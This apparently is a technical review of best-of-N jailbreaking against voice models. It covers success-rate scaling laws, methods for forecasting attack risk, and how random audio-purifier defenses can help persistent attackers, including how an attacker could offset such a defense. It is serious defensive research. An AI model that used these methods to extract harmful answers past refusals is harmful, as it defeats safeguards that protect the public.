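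They chose the edits by Bayesian optimization, which, unlike best-of-N, uses earlier results to decide what to try next. Each setting consisted of two numbers, one for which edits to combine and one for how strong to make them. The software measured how closely each reply resembled a set of standard refusals, then picked a new setting that seemed likely to reduce the resemblance.

Song and colleagues also required the edited prompt to keep its meaning. They transcribed recordings edited at different strengths, scored how similar the transcripts were to the original text, and had people judge at what strength the meaning was lost. Similarity fell sharply when the speed was below 0.6 times normal or above 1.2 times normal. According to Hughes and colleagues' formulas, about a quarter of best-of-N copies have speeds outside that range.

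Two measures of success gave opposite results. One counted replies without any stock refusal phrase, such as "Sorry, I can't", and the other counted replies that GPT-4o classified as violating a usage policy.

| Model | No refusal phrase, before → after edits | Policy violation, before → after edits |
|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 35.6% → 43.3% | 57.7% → 47.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 49.1% → 52.6% | 66.4% → 53.7% |
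| DiVA | 58.0% → 67.4% | 58.0% → 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.1% → 73.7% | 77.3% → 75.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% → 31.4% | 35.0% → 24.9% |

After the edits, all five models used fewer refusal phrases, but they also broke the policy less often, and their replies became less relevant to the prompts. The policy-violation figures therefore don't support Song and colleagues' conclusion that the edits significantly weakened the models' safety. The most likely explanation is that the search avoided replies that sound like refusals, as it was designed to, and that many of the new replies were confused or evasive. The average harmfulness score did rise slightly for four of the five models, but AJailBench is still weak evidence that a directed search gets more harmful help than the unedited prompts do.

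### Newer models

The success rates that Hughes and colleagues found may not apply to the voice models of 2026. Tests on somewhat later models suggest that progress has been uneven. *AHELM* (2025), a broad evaluation of voice models, includes spoken jailbreak prompts that other researchers originally wrote for GPT-4o. These prompts rely on wording rather than on sending many altered copies.

The December 2024 version of GPT-4o's audio model refused 99.4% of the jailbreak prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 53.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.9%, about the same as early versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro (51.1%) and Flash (31.7%). OpenAI may have trained its models against these particular attacks, a possibility *AHELM* also raises. A high refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts doesn't rule out success with best-of-N. The October 2024 version of GPT-4o's audio model refused 97.8% of the prompts, but Hughes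 and colleagues used best-of-N to get answers to 71% of their requests from GPT-4o Realtime, a related service from the same period.

In 2026, Feng and colleagues found a much lower success rate for open models, but they tried at most 20 versions of each request. Their result does not show that newer models would hold up better against 7,200 versions.

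## Why does repetition succeed when a single change does little?

If researchers speed up 159 requests and send each one once, they measure how often the model answers on a single attempt. A well-trained model rarely does, with or without the change. A best-of-N attacker tries each request many times and needs only one answer. Even a small chance of success per attempt adds up quickly over repeated attempts, though how quickly depends on how much that chance varies from one request to the next.

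### The chance of at least one answer

Let p be the per-attempt success probability, the chance that the model answers one attempt at one request. Each attempt uses a new random change and gets a newly sampled reply, so p is an average over both kinds of luck. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the attacker succeeds in every other case:

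chance of at least one answer in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt gets an answer, is 0.5%. A change that doubled it to 1% would add half a percentage point in a single-attempt test, too little to notice among 159 requests. A hundred attempts at the original 0.5% have a 39% chance of getting at least one answer.

The formula applies to one request, but an attack success rate is measured over many, and some are much harder than others. Suppose half the requests have p = 5% and half have p = 0.05%. The last column shows what would happen if every request had the average p, about 2.5%.

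| Attempts per request | Easier half answered | Harder half answered | Attack success rate | Attack success rate if all were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 5% | 52% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 39% | 70% | 100% |
| 7,200 | 100% | 97% | 99% | 100% |

The attack success rate after one attempt is the same in both cases, so it is not enough to predict which of the two curves will follow. When difficulty varies, the attack succeeds almost immediately on the easier requests but takes hundreds or thousands of attempts on the harder ones.

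Real requests vary at least this much. The data Hughes and colleagues drew from their test of 480 random sets of changes contain 902 successes. If these all came from one run on Gemini 1.5 Flash, as seems likely, about 1.2% of the 76,320 attempts (480 for each of 159 requests) worked. If every request had had the same 1.2% chance of success per attempt, more than 99% would have succeeded within 480 attempts. In the main test, 29% of requests had still not succeeded after 7,200 attempts.

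Sampling ended early for some of those 29% because of a false alarm from the automated judge, which had a 14% false-positive rate on this model. But false alarms can explain only part of the gap. A request that resists all 7,200 attempts probably has a p below about 1 in 2,400.

Hughes and colleagues also counted the attempts each request needed before the first success. Within a run, the counts were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about as many requests needed 10 to 100 attempts as needed 100 to 1,000. Much of the difficulty seems to come from the request itself, since requests that were hard on one model tended to be hard on others. With human voices, the share of the 480 sets that succeeded on a request had a correlation of 0.58 between Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro. Among text models, the rank correlation was typically 0.6 to 0.8.

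### How unequal requests produce a power law

Hughes and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the attack success rate for many models, whether the requests are typed, spoken or shown as images:

−log(attack success rate) = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. This relationship is called a power law and gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. The constant b determines how quickly extra attempts raise the success rate. It was similar for many models, while a varied widely. The paper's text results at 1,000 and 10,000 attempts imply a b of about 0.24 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.27 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.39 for GPT-4o.

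If b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the left-hand side, which is the same as taking the square root of the attack success rate. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 59% of the spoken requests within 7,200 attempts. With that value of b, 72,000 attempts would raise the rate to about 77%.

To test the law, Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the final result. The predictions were off by an average of 2.5 percentage points for audio (at 7,200 attempts), 4.4 for text and 6.3 for images.

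The good fit is puzzling, because the formula for a single request gives a different curve. When (1 − p)^N is small, −log of the success chance is approximately (1 − p)^N itself, which shrinks exponentially with N. That is much faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how the slower curve arises. (Several of them, including Hughes, also worked on the best-of-N paper.)

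Their explanation starts from the fact that (1 − p)^N is close to 1 when p is far below 1/N and close to 0 when p is far above it. After N attempts, then, the requests still unanswered are roughly those with p below 1/N. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 clears most of the requests with p between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and the next 9,000 attempts clear the next band. The overall curve therefore depends on how many requests lie in each band. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that for large N it follows a power law if the density of requests near p = 0 has this form:

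density of p ≈ C × p^(b−1), which gives −log(attack success rate) ≈ C × Γ(b) × N^(−b)

C is a constant, and Γ is the gamma function, whose value here is constant once b is fixed. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the results implies this density. With b = 0.3, the density rises steeply as the chance of success per attempt approaches zero, so there are many very hard requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt fails drops exponentially as attempts increase, but there are always harder requests for which it has barely begun to drop.

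Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed the best-of-N data and, as expected, found exponential curves for individual requests. They could also explain why Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight text model, was an exception, with an attack success rate that rose faster than a power law. Every request to this model succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of extremely hard requests slowed the curve.

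The power law therefore depends on the set of requests as well as the model. The same model would give an exponential curve if all the requests were equally hard. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmarks have the mix that produces a power law partly because their designers want a range of difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to results that show a neat pattern.

### Forecasting the risk from fewer attempts

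A developer may be able to run only 100 attempts per request and have to forecast what 10,000 would achieve. The forecast is difficult because some requests have had no successes so far. Hughes and colleagues' standard method treats the chance of success per attempt for these requests as zero, and its forecasts were too low for the models with the highest final success rates. They also tried assigning these requests small random chances of success. That reduced the error for typed requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3.3 percentage points to 0.9, but it made the forecast for image requests to the same model 32 points too high.

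In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) object to fitting a straight line. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The slope may also differ between small and large N. Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes and attempts for each request. No successes in 100 attempts then counts as evidence that p is small, without forcing it to be zero. They also use most of the attempts on the hardest requests, since these determine the result at large N.

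Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the same distribution to get a short forecasting rule. If n is the number of attempts already made, the share of requests still unanswered after N attempts is roughly

unanswered after N ≈ (unanswered after n) × (n/N)^α

where α comes from the fitted distribution and plays the part of b. They tested the rule on three text attacks, two models and two automated judges. Using 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate at 1,000, it was off by 1.66 points on average. A naive method that takes each request's observed success rate at face value was off by 12.04. For random spelling and capitalization changes against GPT-4.1 mini, the naive forecast was 77%, the new rule gave 89%, and the true figure was 93%, according to one of the judges.

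Feng, Liu and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. On a single attempt against GPT-4.1 mini, random text changes did worse than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, but by 15 attempts they did better. A developer who tests each attack only once could easily dismiss the one that poses the greater risk.

Biroli (2026) disputes that the power law is exact, arguing in *Escaping Alignment* that difficulty follows something closer to a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a power law needs, so b slowly increases as N grows. A power law fitted to early attempts would then underestimate the later success rate. This is consistent with *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, where the forecasts were low and the curves for some models, including GPT-4o, bend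 slightly in that direction.

Biroli fitted this model to at most 100 changed prompts per request and used it to predict results for 10,000. The tests covered five text models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the changes were random noise added to each model's internal representation of the words. These tests are quite different from playing fast speech over music to a voice model. For audio, the most direct evidence is still the simple power law's 2.5-point error, which comes from only four models and a sevenfold extrapolation.

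The attempts can also be spread across many people and different queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that queries a model nearly always refuses often have a small chance, frequently below 1%, of getting a harmful answer. They used the queries with the highest chances in a small sample to estimate the highest chance in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to make an estimate for 90,000, it was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse tests.

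### New sounds or new replies?

With each best-of-N attempt, the attacker sends a different sound and the model draws a new random reply. The arithmetic above combines the two effects. If the attacker resends the same file, only the reply varies, so comparing the two approaches shows how much the audio changes contribute.

Suppose that, for some request, one altered copy in ten has a 15% chance of getting an answer each time it is sent, and the other nine have no chance. The average p is 1.5%. An attacker who makes a new copy for each of 100 attempts succeeds 78% of the time. An attacker who sends one copy 100 times succeeds only about 10% of the time, because nine copies in ten never work. If every copy had the same 1.5% chance, both attackers would succeed 78% of the time, so making new copies would not help.

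To measure the effect of resending alone, Hughes and colleagues sent the unaltered recordings up to 500 times each at temperature 1. With 500 attempts, changed audio succeeded on 3 times as many requests as unchanged audio on GPT-4o and 4.75 times as many on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Resending alone therefore achieved about a third of the full effect on GPT-4o and a fifth on Gemini. Because that share is substantial, any study that reports the best of many edited versions should also report the result of as many unedited ones.

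To test whether the gain came from variety or from altered audio in general, Hughes and colleagues ran best-of-N on Gemini 1.5 Flash with the standard deviation of the changes set to zero, so every copy had normal speed, pitch and volume and the same level of background sound. The attack success rate still rose over 480 attempts, but much more slowly than with random settings. Resending the same altered audio therefore works much less well than altering it differently each time.

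Temperature controls the other source of variety. At temperature 0 the model's reply is nearly fixed, so an altered copy either works or doesn't, and p is the share of copies that work. Best-of-N remained effective at this setting, though its success rate on text was between 0.7 (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) percentage points lower than at temperature 1. Resending unchanged text at temperature 0 achieved almost nothing on most models.

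The gap between the two temperatures was larger for audio than for text or images. Hughes and colleagues suggest that voice services filter incoming sound, which could remove some of the variety before the sound reaches the model. For example, GPT-4o appears to use voice activity detection, which separates speech from other sounds. The audio comparison also stopped at 1,200 attempts, compared with 7,200 for images and 10,000 for text, so the runs at temperature 0 had fewer attempts in which to catch up. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, temperature 1 worked better for the attacker than 1.2, so more randomness doesn't always help.

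Biroli's model puts all these sources of luck into one expression. The chance that a particular changed prompt gets a harmful reply is

p = e^(−α − η/T)

where α is a barrier that belongs to the request (not the α in the forecasting rule above), η is a second barrier that depends on the random change, and T is the temperature. Take a request with α = 2. A lucky change with η = 0.5 succeeds 8.2% of the time at temperature 1 and 5.0% at temperature 0.5. An unlucky one with η = 4 drops from 0.25% to less than 0.005%. Lowering the temperature thus hurts the unlucky changes far more, and an attacker who draws enough changes will find some lucky ones. Taken literally, the formula gives no successes at all at temperature 0, which the best-of-N results contradict, so it can only be a guide for moderate temperatures.

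The number of changed prompts and the number of replies to each can be set separately. Biroli found that asking for several replies to each changed prompt can use computing power more efficiently than changing the prompt every time.

Varying the words can work even better than varying the sound. In a side experiment, Hughes and colleagues left the audio unchanged and began each attempt with a random choice from their 164 spoken prefixes. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best single prefix worked on 34.0% of requests and the average one on 5.8%, but trying different ones raised the attack success rate to 74.2%. These prefixes are much stronger than a change of pitch, but here too a varied set succeeds on far more requests than its best member does.

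### Looking for a reusable sound

Hughes and colleagues searched in several ways for an audio change that an attacker could reuse to get past refusals on every request. Even the best of the 480 random sets of changes worked on no more than 4% of the requests.

That 4% may be luck. If about 1.2% of attempts succeed, a typical set should succeed on about two of the 159 requests. Among 480 equally good sets, the luckiest should succeed on about six or seven, or roughly 4%. The best set's result is therefore no evidence that it works better than the rest.

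Deliberate searches did little better. One method built up a combination of changes step by step. At each step, it tried up to 50 candidate changes on 60 requests and added the one that raised the success rate most. This moderately improved the results on those 60 requests, but not on a separate set. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly shifts its random draws toward the settings that have worked best, showed no upward trend. This was true even on borderline requests that models answered about half the time, where any improvement should have been easy to see.

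Hughes and colleagues found no link between a request's topic and the audio settings that worked on it, such as hacking questions working best at high speed. When they grouped successful settings by similarity, the requests in each group did not have related topics. The vectors that a Whisper encoder computed for successful and unsuccessful copies did not separate either.

They also trained classifiers to predict which attempts would succeed, using the 902 successes and an equal number of failures. For each attempt, the classifiers received the six random values and a Whisper encoding of the original recording. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random success above a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The best type of classifier scored 0.65, or 0.68 without the encoding.

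The difference between 0.65 and 0.68 could be chance, since the test data had only about 540 attempts. It makes sense that the recording didn't help, because each request contributed as many failures as successes, so knowing that a request was easy gave the classifier no advantage. The six values carry a real signal, but it is too weak to help an attacker much.

Hughes and colleagues plotted the settings that had worked on Gemini 1.5 Flash and found that they tended to cluster, which seems to conflict with the failed searches. They suggest that models become vulnerable when audio moves further from the kind of audio they were trained on.

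A simpler explanation is that some settings never work because the model can't make out the words. Successes must then come from the remaining range, and a classifier can do better than guessing just by learning to recognize unintelligible copies. The clustering is weak evidence because k-means, the method that colored the clusters, always divides the data into as many groups as the user asks for, here five. A convincing test would also have to show that failed settings are arranged differently from successful ones.

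There is one hint that successful recordings sound different from unsuccessful ones. When the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to describe both kinds, it more often called the successful ones robotic, monotone and free of background noise. But every best-of-N copy contains some background noise, so the descriptions cannot be entirely accurate, and another language model summarized them.

### How often a successful recording works again

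Reliability is how often a successful recording works again when resent. Hughes and colleagues measured it by sending each successful recording to Gemini 1.5 Flash 200 more times at temperature 1. They then altered the recordings slightly to see whether they still worked.

| What they sent | Average share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The same file | 14.57% |
| A new file made with the same settings, which sounds identical | 9.66% |
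| The request with "please" and "thanks" added, same settings | 2.45% |
| The request sped up by 10%, same settings | about 1.5% |

The second row is possible because the program that changes the speed is itself partly random. When it processes the same recording twice with the same settings, more than half of the audio samples differ slightly. These differences are inaudible, but the success rate still fell by a third.

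Hughes and colleagues conclude that best-of-N mainly exploits randomness. For many requests, the most likely reply to a successful recording is still a refusal, and the attacker happened to get one of the rare exceptions. Half of the successful recordings worked again no more than about 2% of the time, which supports this view because a new random copy does almost as well.

A random copy worked about 1.2% of the time across all requests, or perhaps 1.7% counting only the requests that the attack eventually broke. If the exact sound made no difference, successful files would also have worked about 1.7% of the time when sent again. Instead, they worked 14.57% of the time, more than eight times as often. A minority of recordings must therefore have had a much better chance than others of the same request, as in the example where one copy in ten accounts for all the successes.

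Some recordings do work better than others, even though no setting proved reusable. The advantage seems to apply only to one request in one particular rendering. After a 10% change in speed, the old settings work about as well as new random ones.

This also helps explain why it is hard to improve on an attack that makes no use of its failed attempts. A search that makes small adjustments to a promising recording relies on similar recordings giving similar results. Hughes and colleagues note that even a small change to a successful recording tends to make it less effective, so an attacker may do just as well by starting again from the original.

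## What happens when a random defense meets an attacker who keeps trying?

A best-of-N attacker makes a new random change for every attempt and learns nothing from the refusals. Suppose a company adds a purifier that also makes a new random change to each incoming recording. The purifier treats the attacker's altered copies the same way as everyone else's speech.

### Two random changes in a row

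Let s(x) be the chance that the model complies when it hears exactly recording x, so the only luck is in how it samples its reply. The attacker draws a change A and sends A(x). The defender draws a change D, and the model hears D(A(x)). For one request, the chance of success per attempt is

without the defense: p = average of s(A(x))

with the defense: p′ = average of s(D(A(x)))

where the averages run over all the random draws. Attacker and defender both draw afresh each time, so the attempts are independent and the repetition formula applies to either value. The defense lowers best-of-N success on this request only if p′ is smaller than p. If p′ is larger, the defense helps the attacker, however unpredictable D is. (This is a deduction from the evidence on best-of-N, not a published result.)

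Randomness alone gives no reason to expect a smaller p′, because D(A(x)) is another randomly changed recording. When the attack and the defense both change speed, pitch or volume, their changes largely merge into one. Speed multipliers and gains multiply, and pitch shifts in cents add.

The attacker can also make smaller changes to compensate for the defender's. In the original attack, the random number behind each change has a standard deviation of 0.25. If the defender uses the same formulas with a standard deviation of 0.15, the attacker can restore the original attack by lowering theirs to 0.20, since 0.15² + 0.20² = 0.25². The model then receives the same mix of speeds, pitches and volumes, apart from small artifacts of processing the sound twice. If the defender uses 0.25, the attacker can leave speed, pitch and volume alone and let the defense change them.

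A defender could choose a wider spread, such as the 0.5 that made best-of-N less effective on Gemini 1.5 Flash. But the defense would also change harmless users' recordings. Even at 0.25, about a third of them would play at less than 0.77 or more than 1.3 times normal speed.

The defense would lower p if D tended to undo A. Setting every recording to the same volume undoes changes in gain, and a good denoising program might remove added background noise, but neither needs random numbers. Even if a program undid every change perfectly, the model's replies would still vary by chance, so repeated attempts would sometimes work.

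No one appears to have published a test of a random audio purifier against a best-of-N attacker. Feng and colleagues tested two defenses against best-of-N on voice models, a protective instruction in the prompt and a separate guard model, but neither changes the sound. *AudioJailbreak* applied two kinds of compression and a method called Audio Turbulence to audio before it reached a model, but tested them only against its own optimized attack.

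*GRM* comes closest to measuring p and p′. In its test, random noise made Qwen2-Audio answer more of the best-of-N copies, so p′ was higher than p. However, the difference was only nine requests out of 104, and the test did not include repeated attempts.

A similar test on text models gave mixed results. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested SmoothLLM, a defense that randomly changes characters in copies of a prompt, on six open-weight models. They used 100 jailbreak prompts written in ordinary language, which, like a plain spoken request, contained no computed signal for the random changes to destroy. With SmoothLLM, the average jailbreak success rate rose from 13.3% to 15.2%. It rose from 24% to 38% on Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 0% to 4% on DeepSeek-R1, but fell from 56% to 49% on IBM's Granite 4.1. The other three models refused every prompt with or without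 SmoothLLM.

The drop on Granite could easily be chance. The rise on Phi-4 is less likely to be chance, but it is the largest of 30 such comparisons in the paper, so luck may have exaggerated it. SmoothLLM also differs from making one random change per attempt, because it takes a majority vote over ten changed copies.

### Why one attempt per request is a poor test

Even a clear drop in single-attempt success would not show that a random defense works against repeated attempts, because requests differ so much in difficulty. In the earlier example, half the requests have a 5% chance of success per attempt and half have a 0.05% chance. Suppose the defense lowers the first figure to 2% but raises the second to 0.2%.

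| Attempts per request | Attack success rate without the defense | Attack success rate with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 93% |

A developer who tested each request once would conclude that the defense had more than halved the risk. At 1,000 attempts, the easier requests succeed with or without the defense, so the result depends on the harder ones, which the defense has made four times as easy.

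Random defenses can have this kind of effect, at least on images. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) tested a defense that adds random noise to every pixel and then smooths the picture. They submitted 100 attack images of handwritten digits for each kind of attack and repeated the experiment 200 times. With smoothing alone, each image fooled the classifier either every time or never, but with random noise added, many fooled it some of the time.

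Their formal definition of robustness does not account for what an attacker could do with those in-between chances. It allows only one submission per original image, so that nobody gets credit for near-copies of one success. That is a sensible way to count distinct successes, but it excludes an attacker who needs only one success and is willing to resend an image to get it.

A defense that made each attempt ten times less likely to succeed on every request would still have some value, because an attacker would need about ten times as many attempts for the same result. With a typical power-law exponent of 0.3, the success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro after 7,200 attempts would fall from 59% to about 35%, and 72,000 attempts would bring it back to 59%. Attempts can be cheap. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 on a text run of up to 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o.

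Researchers could measure the effect without much difficulty by repeating the test that applied 480 random sets of changes to each of 159 requests, once without a purifier and once with one. Each run would take 76,320 attempts and give an estimate of the success rate for each request, including those that are hard to jailbreak. They would also need a run with a fixed version of the purifier, to separate the effect of the change it makes from the effect of its randomness.

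### Sending the same file again

An attacker can save a recording that worked once and send it again instead of making a new copy each time. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, such recordings worked again about 15% of the time on average, but only about 1.5% of the time when the request was 10% faster. If a random defense lowers the success rate by as much, the attacker's chance of getting at least one answer is as follows.

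| Replays of the saved recording | Success at 15% per replay | Success at 1.5% per replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 80% | 14% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 78% |

The defense makes the recording much less useful to someone who downloads it and plays it once. If a program replays it automatically, the attack takes about ten times as long. Half of the saved recordings rarely worked a second time even without the defense, so it could not make them much less reliable.

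A random defense can also make a voice model answer a recording it would otherwise always refuse. Without random changes, a model that always picks its most likely next token responds to the same file the same way every time, so if it refuses a file once, it will refuse it on every later attempt. If the company then adds random changes and the model answers 1% of the changed versions, someone who submits the identical file 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. After 500 submissions, the chance is over 99%.

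Peri and colleagues' experiment with SpeechGPT resembles this case, since adding random noise led the model to give harmful replies to some recordings it had first answered safely. But some of those replies may have come from the repeated attempts alone.

Most voice models already sample their replies, so resending can work even without a random defense. Adding one still tends to help the person who resends, because each submission then gets a new changed version. With a fixed change, the attacker is stuck with one version. In symbols, if s is the chance for one changed version,

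average of [1 − (1 − s)^N] ≤ 1 − (1 − average of s)^N

The left side is the expected chance of success from sending one version N times, and the right side is the chance from drawing a new version each time. The two are equal only if N is 1 or all versions have the same chance of success. In the earlier example, where only one copy in ten could ever work, the chance of success after 100 attempts was 10% with a single version and 78% with a new version each time. A random defense makes these new versions for the attacker, who would otherwise have to make them.

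### The Nag Factor

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues studied this problem in image classifiers. They call it the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. Their attacker wants the classifier to make at least one mistake and can submit the same picture many times at little cost or risk. The attacker sees only the returned label and does not need to optimize anything. A group of people who each submit the picture once would have the same effect.

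Let h be the chance that a random defense gives the right label on one submission. (Lucas and colleagues call this p, so theirs is the p^N argument.) The chance that it is right on all N submissions is h^N. A defense that draws its random numbers once and reuses them is deterministic. It has the same chance h of being right on the first submission, and it repeats that answer on every later one. If h is 90%, the deterministic version has a 90% chance of being right on all ten of ten submissions, and the random version has a 35% chance.

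The advantage holds only on average. The fixed version mislabels about 10% of pictures, and it gets those same pictures wrong every time. The random version would label each of them correctly nine times out of ten, which is better for a user who submits a picture once but little help against someone who can retry.

Lucas and colleagues tested the argument on CIFAR-10, a set of small color pictures in ten classes. The defense was randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to n copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of every test picture through the classifier, shuffled the results, and divided them into groups of n. The most common label in each group counted as one prediction, so n = 100 gave 1,000 predictions per picture. They could then calculate how often the defense would misclassify that picture.

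For the deterministic version, they reset the random number generator before each prediction so it always used the same n noise patterns. The deterministic version's accuracy stayed flat no matter how many times the attacker tried. The random version's accuracy fell with more attempts and dropped below the deterministic version's for every n they tested, including the 100 copies used in the original defense.

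The attacker in this experiment used unperturbed pictures and waited for the defense's own noise to cause an error, so the experiment is closer to a plain spoken request than to an optimized attack.

Findings about classifiers carry over only partly to voice models, because a jailbreak requires more than an error. For a classifier, any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker, and noise easily causes wrong labels. A voice model that mishears a request is more likely to give a confused or irrelevant reply than useful harmful instructions. Random changes may therefore produce many errors but few jailbreaks, and the Nag Factor could be much weaker for a given amount of noise.

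The other difference is that the classifiers' only randomness came from the added defense, so holding the defense's random numbers constant made the whole system deterministic. A voice model also samples its reply at random, so a company that held a purifier's random numbers constant would still have to run the model at temperature 0. Hughes and colleagues found some variation in commercial services even at that setting.

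### What randomness does protect against

Lucas and colleagues also attacked fixed and random versions of three defenses with optimized perturbations, giving the attacker full access to the model. The fixed and random versions of randomized smoothing were about equally robust once each used five or more noisy copies. The two versions also had nearly identical robustness for a defense that adds noise to the picture and then adjusts it until it looks more like the training data.

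The third defense, a purifier called DiffPure, adds random noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Here the randomness did seem to matter.

| Noise patterns that DiffPure used | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One, always the same | 67% |
| Two, in alternation | 83% |
| Fresh random noise each time | 88% |

With three patterns, the result was the same as with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues emphasize that the fixed version kept most of the protection, which they attribute to the denoising. But the loss of 21 percentage points is large and goes against their broader claim that making a defense deterministic does not reduce its robustness. A plausible reason is that an attacker can fit a perturbation to one known noise pattern more easily than to several.

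*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes even more of the defense's effect to randomness. In its tests, attackers who knew the random draws could defeat diffusion-based purifiers. This suggests that the purifiers had mostly worked by hiding the direction in which to attack, and that they remove little of the perturbation itself.

The 88% figure may not hold up against stronger tests. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) argues that earlier evaluations of diffusion purifiers calculated the attack incorrectly and checked each attack image against only one random purification. The defense collapsed when the calculation was corrected and resubmission was allowed. In *TARO* (2026), which repeats an attack from *DiffBreak* on CIFAR-10, a version of DiffPure scored 0.0% accuracy, while two other purifiers, including TARO's own, did substantially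 better. That attack makes smooth, low-frequency changes that are hard for a denoiser to remove, so the result is not directly comparable with the 88%.

Resubmission can also change how an attacker designs the perturbation. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, found that the usual averaging over the defense's random draws can leave the attack without a clear direction, because different draws require different changes. They instead concentrated on the draws under which the defense was most vulnerable. This suits an attacker who can resubmit, because the perturbation only has to work some of the time. Testing each attack image once would miss much of the risk from resubmission.

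Random defenses have worked better against attackers who can only send queries and see the results. Such an attacker typically tries two slightly different inputs, keeps the one that scores closer to the goal, and repeats. If the defense randomly shifts the scores by much more than the real difference between the two inputs, each comparison is little better than a guess. The attacker can average over repeated queries, but reducing the noise by a factor of ten takes about 100 times as many queries.

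*Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that a defended image classifier had 92.6% accuracy under such attacks, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Sharad and colleagues also found that randomness helped against attackers who did not know about the defense. Attackers with full knowledge defeated all three random defenses in the study, though more randomness forced them to use more computation or larger perturbations.

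This protection does little against best-of-N, which doesn't compare attempts and has no search to disrupt. A random defense would interfere with methods such as the Bayesian optimization in AJailBench, which chooses new audio settings based on earlier replies. But Hughes and colleagues' directed searches for a reusable audio change did poorly even without a defense. A random defense would therefore mostly hinder the kind of attack that already performed poorly, and an attacker could switch from searching to random sampling.

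### Robustness against invariance

A defender also has to keep the model useful while changing its inputs. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, show that this can cancel the protection. They call a model F invariant to a random change T if

F(T(x)) = F(x) for every input x and every draw of T

An invariant model works just as well with the defense on, because the random changes don't affect its output. For the same reason, the defense cannot stop any attack. A model that is only partly invariant can gain some protection, but it also makes more mistakes on harmless inputs.

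Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that sorts numbers into two groups. Each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one centered on −1 and the other on +1, and the classifier sorts each number by its sign. An attacker can shift each number slightly. The defense adds a random number with an average of 1 to each input, which pushes many of them to the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. The defender then moves the boundary to correct for the average shift and takes a majority vote over many random draws to remove the remaining noise.

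The table shows the results of their formulas for an attacker who can shift a number by 0.5 and a defense whose random number has a standard deviation of 1.

| Stage | Correct with no attack | Share of those that survive an attack | Correct under attack, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84% | 82% | 69% |
| Random number added | 71% | 86% | 61% |
| Boundary moved to match | 76% | 84% | 64% |
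| Majority vote over many draws | 84% | 82% | 69% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, where the defense seems to help until the defender restores the classifier's accuracy. They prove that in this setting robustness always falls as invariance rises. The last column, which is not in their paper, shows that adding the random number never increases the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under attack. It only raises the survival rate among the inputs that the classifier still gets right before any attack, because the classifier now gets many of the fragile ones wrong without being attacked.

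The researchers found the same trade-off in real image classifiers. One defense applied up to six random transformations to each picture. After they retrained the classifier on transformed pictures, its accuracy with the defense on rose above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. Retraining also made attacks much more effective against a defense that added noise instead, though that defense still helped somewhat.

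Many published defenses had too little randomness to require a special attack. Gao and colleagues revisited five defenses that other researchers had broken by averaging over random draws. An ordinary attack with adjusted settings and no averaging still succeeded 96% to 100% of the time, usually with far less computation. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly concludes that adding randomness rarely helps a defense unless there is a principled reason for it.

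Voice models are hard to protect with ordinary audio changes for much the same reason. Developers train them on varied recordings so that they can understand fast speakers, high voices and speech over music. Hughes and colleagues suggest that this training may explain why single changes had so little effect on success rates. A purifier limited to changes that the model handles well would probably have little effect on a plain spoken request. Harsher changes would lead to more refusals, but partly by making speech hard to understand, including speech from harmless users.

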